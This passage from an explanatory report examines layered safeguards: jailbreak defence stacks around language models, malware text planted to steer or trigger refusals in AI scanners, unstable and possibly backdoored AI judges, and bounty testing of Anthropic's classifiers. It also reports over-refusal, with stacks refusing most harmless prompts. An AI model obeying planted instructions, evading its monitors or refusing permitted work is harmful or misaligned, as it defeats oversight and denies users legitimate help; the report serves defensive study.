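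On the photographs, attackers could beat feature squeezing with smaller changes than they needed to beat its stronger component alone. The search for the smallest changes was probably imperfect, because an image that beats the combination should normally beat that component too.

He and colleagues also measured how often images made to fool one of the three detectors fooled the others. Images made for either of two detectors fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little. Images made for the third fooled each of the others only about 20% of the time. The same changes often worked on more than one detector, unlike in the spam filters that Biggio and colleagues modelled, where each detector required its own changes and the work added up.

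### Larger and more diverse ensembles

Later researchers tried training the networks better and combining more of them. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged the predictions of two ordinary networks. The pair still labelled 38% of the altered photographs correctly after a short attack but only 2% after a long one, so most of the apparent protection came from stopping the attack too early.

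Training the networks on altered images helped much more. Two networks trained this way separately and then paired labelled 47% of the images correctly under the long attack, the same as one larger network with about as many parameters as the pair. Training the pair as a single model, on images altered to fool both networks together, raised this to 52%.

A defence can also look strong because its designers didn't find the right attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences, including an ensemble whose members were trained to differ. Nearly all the designers had already tested their own defence against attacks adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a new defence with training on altered images often left a classifier less robust than the training alone.

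In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) report the most favourable results for large ensembles. They took a majority vote among 22 classifiers, each given the image after a different transformation, such as a rotation. Ensembles with more members and more varied transformations usually made fewer errors on attacks designed for an unprotected classifier.

An attacker with full knowledge of the ensemble fooled it 7.4% of the time when limited to small changes, and 71.8% of the time under the loosest limit. The stronger attack distorted the images heavily and took about 170 times as long per image as an attack on an unprotected classifier, though that was still only 34 seconds of computing. In a test on digits, a separate detector caught 89.8% of the heavily altered images. But the attack had not targeted that detector, which was adapted from one that He et al. had beaten.

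### Seven safeguards around a language model

Researchers usually test defences for language models one at a time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews several large comparisons of attacks and defences and notes that none had tested combinations systematically.

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a seven-layer defence around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated most of the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat from the same year. For each of 100 harmful requests, they tried to find a prompt that would make the model comply. They chose Vicuna as the main target because it often complies under attack, and layers that never fail can't be tested for shared failures. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

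Five of the layers can block a prompt:

- The likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable.
- The token filter looks for unusual fragments of text.
- The early probe and the middle probe are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity at two different depths.
- The guard model is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses.

The other two change how the model responds. The refusal prompt is a standing instruction that pushes the model towards refusing. The voting layer runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the responses comply or refuse, and returns one from the majority.

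As Yang points out, only one of the seven is a language-model judge and none is a set of hand-written rules. The study therefore doesn't test the combination that did best in Yang's experiment.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two automated attacks, each using full knowledge of the layer it targeted. They ran each attack three times against each layer, for 300 attempts in total. The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered.

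| Layer | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting layer | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference to the first attack. In a fixed test, the middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first attack produced.

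Against the second attack, the guard model let through 19% of attempts, compared with 22% for the model with no protection. The guard looks like the only layer worth keeping if the first attack is the only test. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that most attempts in the second attack still failed against the guard, but most also failed without it. The searches against each layer started from prompts found by the search without defences, so 22% may be too low a baseline and the guard may help more than this comparison suggests.

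A real attacker can try both attacks. At least one of them got past the guard in 64 of the 300 attempts (21%). At least one got past the refusal prompt, which was the best layer against the second attack, in 76%.

The guard and the refusal prompt seem complementary, because each was strongest against the attack that the other handled badly. Littlewood and Strigini recommended choosing layers this way. But Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the two together, and an attacker who faced both might find prompts that neither attack produced.

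### Three questions about shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed show that three questions about a layered defence need separate answers: whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each layer, whether two layers let through the same prompts, and what gets through the whole stack.

Suppose two attackers each target a different layer, and both succeed with requests 1 to 5. The two layers are vulnerable to the same requests. But the attackers used different prompts, and each layer might block every prompt written for the other, so none of those prompts would get past both. An attacker who targets both layers at once might still find new prompts that get three of the five requests through.

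### Whether the same requests get past each layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed took the six layers other than the guard and calculated, for each of the fifteen pairs, how strongly a request's success against one layer correlated with its success against the other. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

However, two runs of the first attack against the model with no defence had a correlation of 0.62. Each run succeeded on about 74% of the requests, so this correlation means that both succeeded on about 67%, compared with about 55% if the runs were unrelated. A similar overlap between two layers therefore doesn't show that the layers have anything in common.

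Five of the fifteen pairs had a correlation above the baseline of 0.62, the highest by only 0.026. The baseline varied from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on the two runs compared, so no pair clearly exceeded it.

Much of the overlap arises because some requests are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded with no defence, the average correlation between layers fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The layers were still far from independent, and a defender would be wrong to assume independence whatever caused the overlap.

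The second attack led to the same conclusion. Its baseline was 0.30, and only one pair exceeded it, by 0.03. On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests with no defence, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to support any conclusion.

The guard's correlation with the other layers was at most 0.11, but this isn't good evidence that it fails independently, because it let through too few of the first attack's prompts to give much to compare. Measuring correlation is therefore least informative for the layers that block the most attacks.

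### Whether two layers let through the same prompts

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one with no defence, and ran all 800 against every layer. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any prompts, so both gave the same results as having no defence. This is why they had a correlation of 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. The token filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard 786.

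The table shows how often the prompts from each search succeeded against each layer, in percent. Bold figures are for prompts tested on the layer they were made for.

| Prompts made for | Likelihood filter | Early probe | Token filter | Middle probe | Refusal prompt | Voting layer | Guard | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | **68** | 68 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 58 | 2 | 68 |
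| Early probe | 73 | **73** | 72 | 72 | 72 | 62 | 0 | 73 |
| Token filter | 73 | 73 | **73** | 72 | 71 | 54 | 1 | 73 |
| Middle probe | 73 | 73 | 73 | **73** | 72 | 49 | 2 | 73 |
| Refusal prompt | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | **79** | 64 | 1 | 73 |
| Voting layer | 74 | 74 | 74 | 59 | 61 | **60** | 1 | 74 |
| Guard | 78 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 55 | **3** | 78 |
| No defence | 76 | 76 | 74 | 75 | 68 | 54 | 1 | **76** |

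Four of the layers almost never changed the result, as the last column of the table shows, so the high figures in most of the table aren't good evidence that prompts transfer between layers. Leaving out the guard, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time on the layer they were made for and 69.5% on the others.

These results depend on the thresholds, which Alotaibi and Ahmed set so that the two filters and two probes would each block about 1% of ordinary instructions. The table also comes from a single run of each search.

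A layer can block many prompts and still add almost no protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it. The token filter blocked only 295 but added more protection, because many of those would have succeeded.

### What gets through the assembled stack

A defender who has tested each layer separately can estimate what will get past the stack by counting the requests that succeeded against every layer. For the first attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of attacking the assembled stack directly.

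| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Best single layer | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token filter and voting layer | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs protected measurably better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack improved on its best layer by about 7 percentage points, compared with the 17 predicted based on the separate tests. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six individual layers would give a prediction of only 14% of attacks getting through, partly because this counts the model's own refusals six times.

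Testing the layers separately made the stacks look safer than they were. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the estimates and the results to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. The attack is partly random, so it can fail on a request in one run and succeed on the same request in the next. Against the unprotected model, it succeeded on about 74% of requests in each run, but on only about 67% in both runs of a pair. Counting only the shared successes would therefore show 7 points of protection when there was no defence. The gaps for the four pairs of layers are similar, at 7 to 9 points.

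An earlier version of the study found the opposite. Separate tests predicted that 19% of requests would get past the six-layer stack, but the direct attack found no prompt that did. The later version changed the filter and probe thresholds, repeated the searches with new random starts, and found prompts that worked for 57% of requests. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a stack is secure. Alotaibi and Ahmed are similarly cautious about the seven-layer stack on Llama-2, where none of 300 attempts succeeded. They say only that the search found nothing within its budget.

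Without the guard, the stack on Llama-2 let through 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3% from separate tests. The refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five layers again added no measurable protection.

The voting layer may even have helped the attacker on Llama-2. With it in place, the first attack succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15% against the unprotected model. Most of this difference came from the search, which happened to find stronger prompts. Of those prompts, 53% succeeded with the layer and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A real effect is plausible, though, because garbling a prompt, which is meant to spoil the attack, might instead disrupt the model's tendency to refuse. The model would then comply with most of the garbled copies, and the layer would return one of those responses.

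Grading errors are another reason to be cautious about small differences in these results. An automated grader decided whether each response was harmful, and its verdict changed about 5% of the time when it graded the same response twice. It also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from successful attacks, so a second grader judged those. One author labelled 618 responses by hand, mainly the hardest cases, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raised the first attack's success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the layer. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 3% with the guard and 74% without it, but they could affect comparisons between the weaker layers.

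The study allowed only one message per attack attempt and no choice between strategies. In other published work, attackers have defeated safeguard pipelines by breaking their stages in sequence.

### What the extra layers cost users

The stack affected harmless prompts much more than it affected attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the layers separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

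The layers tended to refuse the same harmless prompts. Without that overlap, the separate tests would have predicted 81%. The assembled stack lost the benefit of the overlap, probably because two of its layers change how the model runs instead of just approving or blocking a prompt. The refusal prompt makes the model more cautious, and the voting layer then runs the cautious model on garbled text, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

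Adding the other six layers to the guard raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%, while the first attack's success rate went from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to measure. Without the guard, the stack let through 57% of the attacked requests but answered only 18% of the harmless prompts, so a harmful request was about three times as likely to get an answer as a harmless one.

These harmless prompts were a hard test because each was the counterpart of a harmful one. On a second set of 400 prompts, drawn from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the full stack refused 99.5%, compared with 16% for the unprotected model. The stack would probably refuse everyday questions less often. But the thresholds set on ordinary instructions did not carry over well to the harmless counterparts. The middle probe blocked 1.8% of the ordinary instructions and 26% of the counterparts.

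Layers also interfere with each other in agents. *DefenseComposer* (2026) studied stacks of defences against planted instructions. With one stack of four defences, the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks. Of the 38 failures, 30 came from compounding blocks or from one defence causing refusals or rewriting text further along. For example, one defence paraphrased text whose exact wording another defence needed, and another could corrupt file identifiers.

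Preserving this information as it passed between defences raised the completion rate to 35%. Some simple pairs of defences completed more tasks than deeper stacks and used less computing. But a search found a way past each of the three stacks tested, so repairing the connections between defences did not make them secure.

An evaluation of a stack can also fail this way. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences meant to protect an agent's memory from planted information. When the researchers first combined them, one component lost access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the component crashed, and they fixed it before the reported tests. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

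## Can the verifier itself become the weak point?

Under the any-alarm rule, a useless verifier doesn't let through anything the other layers would have stopped, but it costs money and may block harmless work, as the seven-layer stack around Vicuna did. A verifier adds a new failure if an attack or accident can do harm only because the verifier is there. Antivirus scanners have a long record of both kinds of failure.

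### Scanners that open hostile files

A scanner has to process the files most likely to contain an attack on it. Ormandy (2016), of Google's Project Zero security research team, published several serious flaws in the engine behind Symantec's antivirus products. Malware often arrives compressed, so the engine had to unpack it, and mistakes in the complicated unpacking code let an attacker use a malicious file to take control of the scanner. The products inspected incoming files automatically, so an attacker only had to send an email, and the recipient didn't have to open it. On Windows, some of the unpacking code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a successful attack gives control of the whole machine.

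A computer without the scanner would have been safe from these attacks. Symantec used the same engine across its product line, and US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016) lists 24 affected products, including some for mail servers and some for personal computers. If a company scanned its email with Symantec in both places, an attacker could use the same flaw against either layer of checking. US-CERT knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaws.

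More thorough checking can also increase the danger. One of the flaws was in code that ran only in the scanner's most aggressive mode. Buying scanners from several vendors doesn't remove the problem, since Project Zero had found similar flaws in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye. If each scanner independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 14% with three scanners and about 40% with ten. Each added scanner reduces the share of malware that gets past the stack but increases the chance that an attacker can take over one of the scanners.

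Ormandy recommends running the unpacking code in a sandbox. If a scanner can only return a verdict, an attacker who takes it over can make it approve a malicious file, which has the same result as an ordinary miss, but can't use it to control the computer. Sandboxing takes engineering work and slows scanning, and Ormandy writes that vendors often cut corners on it.

### When the scanner misreads the file

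Moving a scanner to a separate server protects the user's machine, but the scanner has to predict how a program on that machine will interpret each file. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes 45 ways to exploit differences between the two interpretations. All 36 antivirus scanners tested were vulnerable to some of these attacks.

Researchers took very simple viruses that the scanners already recognised and changed only the information describing each file's type and structure, not the malicious code. The scanner then misread the file, while the intended program opened it normally. In this case the scanner fails to help but doesn't create a new danger.

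One of the 45 exploits worked against 35 of the 36 scanners, while two others worked against only one scanner each. A second scanner would usually stop the narrow exploits but almost never the broad one.

Jana and Shmatikov argue that it is extremely difficult to fix this by building a scanner that reads every file exactly as the destination program does, because the scanner would have to copy the behaviour of every version of every program, including its bugs. After years of testing, OpenOffice and Microsoft Office still interpreted files differently in hundreds of ways. Scanning each file on the user's machine as it is opened doesn't stop the exploits that use executable programs and Office documents.

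Wu and colleagues showed that a judge has a similar problem when it receives only an agent's command, because what the command does can depend on files the judge never receives.

### Text addressed to the judge

A language-model judge may follow instructions in the material it inspects, so an attacker can put instructions there for it. Malware authors have tried this since at least January 2025, according to *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which describes 84 malware samples that Cisco's security researchers collected up to July 2026. The earliest sample contained a comment that told AI tools the program was harmless and had no effect on how the program ran. Over the next 15 months, the researchers found this comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four groups or individuals.

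In Cisco's tests, the most effective versions of the method steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier attempt, a malware prototype that contained text telling AI models to report no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the instruction and continued their analysis.

The effect of such text outside a laboratory is harder to judge. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a package in npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that contained a hidden message describing the package as safe. The package had been available for almost two years and had been downloaded 18,988 times, but these figures don't show that the message fooled any scanner. Koi Security, a software security company, found the package because its scanner flagged the message itself.

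A stack is harder to attack because text that persuades a judge may also alert a filter that looks for such text. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to influence a model, so a defender can always search for it. But a search for known phrases could miss new wording, and a phrase that sounds like an ordinary comment is harder to flag without false alarms.

### When a refusal counts as approval

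Some attackers try to stop the judge from giving any verdict. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through software packages. The sample contained text designed to trigger a model's safety guardrail, a separate layer that cuts off responses on dangerous subjects. Researchers at the security company JFrog gave the file to several models. The guardrail blocked the analysis every time they used Claude, and also when they accessed Gemini through its API. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model all identified the malware.

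In some cases, the researchers saw a model begin to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, so the blocked models had not necessarily been fooled. One safety layer disabled another, although each worked as intended. Making a model more cautious can therefore make it less reliable as a malware scanner. The test used a single file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails.

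According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 tried the same approach, putting refusal-triggering text in a script that it used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET describes this as an attempt to stop an AI scanner before it reached the malicious code.

A refusal does little harm if other checks still examine the file. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that conventional methods such as pattern matching and behavioural rules still work, and that the trick targets systems that rely on a language model first. A refusal becomes dangerous when a system treats it as "nothing found", or when the system's owner has replaced the older checks with the model.

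Cohen recommends that a refusal never count as a pass and that the file go instead to a person, a sandbox or a conventional scanner. This is the safer default, but it lets anyone who can add refusal-triggering text to a harmless file delay that file, and enough such files could overwhelm the people who review them.

### Judges that change their minds over wording

A judge's verdict can also change when nobody is trying to influence it. Ghanem cites a study in which Ullah and colleagues tested eight language models on finding security flaws in code. Trivial renaming changed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers also use judges for other tasks. But an attacker who can keep rewording an action doesn't need to understand a judge this unstable to get past it. If each harmless rewording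 had an independent one-in-six chance of turning a rejection into an approval, five rewordings would succeed about 60% of the time.

Developers can reduce the attacker's influence by clearly marking the inspected material as data, as Cohen recommends, but models don't reliably respect that boundary. Developers can also withhold the material from the judge, as Anthropic does with tool results in Claude Code, but the judge may then lack facts it needs.

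Least privilege, giving a component only the access its job requires, limits the damage if a judge follows an attacker's instructions. Check Point Research warns that some AI tools for analysing malware can run commands on the analyst's machine, and it made sure its own model could do no harm before testing the prototype. A hijacked judge that can only approve or block may let a harmful action through, but one that can also open files and run commands gives the attacker a second agent to misuse. However, a judge without tools can't investigate a doubtful action.

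### One faulty component in many places

The largest failure of a security product so far happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's tool for checking such updates had a bug that let the faulty one through.

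Releasing the update to a small group of computers first would have limited the damage, but everyone else would have waited longer for protection against new attacks.

Attackers can also compromise a verifier by tampering with its published software. Trivy is a security scanner that many developers run automatically with every software build. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March 2026. They also put malware that steals passwords and keys in place of 76 of the 77 published versions of a tool that runs Trivy. Build systems hold many such secrets, so a scanner running inside one may be able to reach them all.

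CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that attackers got into the European Commission's cloud accounts through a compromised version of the Trivy scanner, which the Commission was using. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained a key that gave them control over other Commission accounts. OODA Loop's *European Commission Confirms Data Breach Linked to Trivy Supply Chain Attack* puts the theft at more than 300 gigabytes, including data tied to the websites of 71 clients. The compromised scanner did much more harm than one that missed every flaw would have done.

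GCVE advises developers to specify the exact copy of a tool, using a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. This would have protected developers who had chosen a safe copy before the attack. But a developer who specifies an exact copy also stops receiving automatic updates, including fixes for the scanner's own flaws. Giving the scanner access to fewer secrets would help even if someone installed a malicious version, though separating the scanner from the rest of the build takes work.

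### What an agent and its judge can share

If an agent and its judge use the same model, they may share hidden flaws as well as ordinary errors. Ghanem cites research showing that attackers could plant harmful material in large training datasets at modest cost. In another experiment, a model trained to insert bugs in response to a trigger kept doing so after safety training. If a company used such a model as both agent and judge, one trigger might cause the agent to write a bug and the judge to overlook it. This danger is plausible but has not been measured. Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that models from one source fail together when they write, defend and test software.

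Choosing a judge from a different vendor removes only some of what it shares with the agent, because both vendors may train on the same public data. The agent and judge may also reach their models through the same software, such as LiteLLM, which developers use to send requests to models from many companies. The GCVE record on Trivy lists two versions of LiteLLM as affected. A compromised copy could sit between an application and both models, even if the models have nothing in common.

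If the agent and the judge share a provider and an outage stops both, the agent can't do any harm until service returns. With different providers, the judge can go offline while the agent keeps working. Using a judge from another provider may therefore reduce shared errors but make it more important to decide what happens when the judge doesn't answer.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful actions and is offline 1% of the time. If the agent carries on without it, the average miss rate rises only to 10.9%, but an attacker who can cause an outage, or wait for one, gets every harmful action through. If the agent stops instead, the attacker gains nothing, but each outage interrupts the user's work. With three judges that are each offline 1% of the time, independently of one another, an agent that stops whenever any of them is offline would be stopped nearly 3% of the time. Claude Code's usual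 fallback is to have the session's own model do the reviewing, which keeps work moving but means the judge is no longer independent.

Several checks can also fail at once because they share ordinary infrastructure. In 2026, Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor extensions, began running several scanners on each extension before publishing it. Koi Security found that all the scanners depended on the same pool of database connections. When the system was overloaded, none of them could start, and the software treated this as if the administrator had not installed any scanners. It then published the extension and recorded it as passed. The process for retrying failed scans had the same flaw.

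Adding more scanners would not have helped, even if they used different methods. Koi Security confirmed the problem in controlled tests, and Open VSX fixed it within three days of the report. Open VSX now treats a scan that fails to run as a failed check, so a busy period can delay harmless extensions.

### Taking less care because a verifier exists

Developers who installed an extension that had skipped the scanners could not tell it from one that had passed. If the "passed" label made them less careful than they would have been without scanning, the verifier made things worse.

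The better the verifier, the more careless people would have to become to cancel its benefit. Suppose developers introduce a serious flaw in 2% of their changes and the verifier misses 10% of flaws. Then 0.2% of changes go out with a flaw. If the developers relax and introduce flaws twice as often, the figure rises to 0.4%, still far below 2%. They would have to introduce flaws ten times as often to cancel the benefit, provided the extra flaws are as easy to catch as the old ones. With a verifier that misses half of all flaws, introducing them twice as often would be enough.

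People may not know which kind of verifier they have. Ghanem cites a test in which a model for finding vulnerabilities scored 68% on a widely used benchmark, using a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Its score fell to about 3% once researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. A team that trusted the original figure could have relaxed its other checks while getting little protection from the model.

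AI tools may make people overconfident. In a controlled study that Ghanem cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is only indirect evidence about verifiers, because the assistant helped write the code rather than check it. People whose work is checked by a tool might become careless in the same way, or they might learn from its warnings to avoid mistakes.

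A person who reviews an agent's actions may already pay so little attention that trusting a judge would make little difference. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught few of the commands that Claude Code's judge had missed, so relying on the judge completely would have raised the combined miss rate by less than one percentage point. Trust in a judge could do more damage earlier, when the user decides which files and accounts the agent may reach. If the user grants wider access because a judge checks the agent's actions, fewer harmful actions may succeed, but each one could do more harm.

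Ghanem points out that even a careful reviewer stops being an independent check after reading the verifier's verdict, because the verdict can influence what the reviewer notices. Withholding the verdict until the reviewer has decided avoids this, but the reviewer then has to examine every case in full, including easy ones the verifier could have settled. A company can also add known dangerous actions to the review queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch. This takes some of the reviewers' time, and the company needs a way to stop the planted actions from running if a reviewer approves them.

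## What have layered checks achieved in deployed AI systems?

Alotaibi and Ahmed used software to attack their seven layers on models from 2023. The best evidence of how much layers hinder skilled human attackers comes from companies that pay outsiders to attack their products, and from the UK government's testers, who record how long they take to get past a model's safeguards.

### One check before the chatbot and one after

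*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic put two classifiers around a chatbot to stop jailbreaks. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The chatbot's own tendency to refuse is a third check.

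Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on nearly every harmful question in a field. Someone without training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional lucky answer would help them little.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report appeared to show a success, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) after the output classifier had flagged the response.

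The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype.

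### Why Anthropic merged the two checks

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) continued testing this kind of design and found that some attacks succeeded because the input and output classifiers worked separately. The input classifier had to decide before there was an answer to examine, and the output classifier never received the prompt, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of what the user had asked.

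The researchers therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. They then tried two cascades to reduce the cost. The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the first system, which is set at 100.

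| System | Serious breaches | Test queries | Breaches per million queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

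One check with access to the whole conversation did at least as well as two checks that each had access to part of it, which is evidence against measuring security by the number of layers. But the numbers are small. At the first system's rate, the exchange classifier would have had about four breaches instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Anthropic also changed the protected model between tests, and later the questions and payments, so the classifiers may not account for all of the improvement.

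The final system begins with a probe of the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then takes a weighted average of the two scores. In the earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model and used about 77% of the safeguard's computation.

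An attacker who gets past the first-stage probe has also got past the second stage, as with the two-stage judge in Claude Code. The second stage improves security only indirectly, by letting Anthropic set the probe to escalate on slight suspicion.

The two stages seem to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier human testing, the probe's scores agreed less with the second classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, although Anthropic had trained all of them on much the same examples. The probe relies on different evidence, as do Yang's rules, which added more behind a judge than a second judge did. Cunningham and colleagues tuned each combination on the same conversations they used to score it, so the advantage may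 be somewhat smaller on other conversations.

These conversations were also a fixed set, and a much simpler probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study stopped working once an attack adapted to it. That attacker had full access to the model, which Anthropic's customers don't have.

Other developers now use similar components. OpenAI added classifiers to its GPT-5.6 safeguards to detect cyber abuse from the model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades that start with a low-compute stage back to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, which used such a stage to discard the easy cases.

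Disguising a request to get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% when they wrapped the questions in one disguise that attackers had used, and to 32.3% with another. An attacker who gets through might therefore receive unreliable instructions, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

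### Expert hours as a price

The only serious breach of the final system took one tester 30 hours, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Either number could be used to measure the effort an attack takes, but the second is nearly 60 times larger because it includes the time of everyone who failed. A talented attacker would need closer to 30 hours, and an average attacker should expect to need closer to 1,736. Even the successful attack didn't get the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

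A bounty programme also may not attract the strongest attackers. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The longest public record of how much effort experts need to jailbreak AI systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, writes that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Davies also reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system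 it has tested.

This is good evidence that safeguards can make attacks take far more effort. It can't show how much any one layer contributed, because a new release usually changes the model, training and classifiers together. To isolate a layer, testers would have to attack the same model with that layer on and off. They would also need different experts of equal skill for each condition, since anyone who had beaten one version would have an advantage on the other.

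The difference between topics is slightly better evidence of what the extra safeguards achieve, since developers concentrate them on weapons. But developers also train models to be especially careful about weapons, so the 5 hours reflects both the safeguards and the training. It seems fairly clear that better models aren't automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. Davies found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and credits the gains to engineering work.

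Attackers improve as well. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours Davies gave for an earlier model, but safeguards may still have improved between the two, because the topic was different and the team had gained experience and better tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the number of expert hours is no longer a good measure of how hard a system is to break.

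An attacker has to find a working method only once. If a thousand people then use a method that took seven hours to find, the search averages about 25 seconds per user. A published search time is therefore most useful together with the time a developer takes to notice the method and block it.

### When the safeguards divert harmless work

Anthropic's most capable models now depend on such safeguards for their release. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, goes to approved organisations. Layers can therefore be worth having for a developer even if they only delay attackers.

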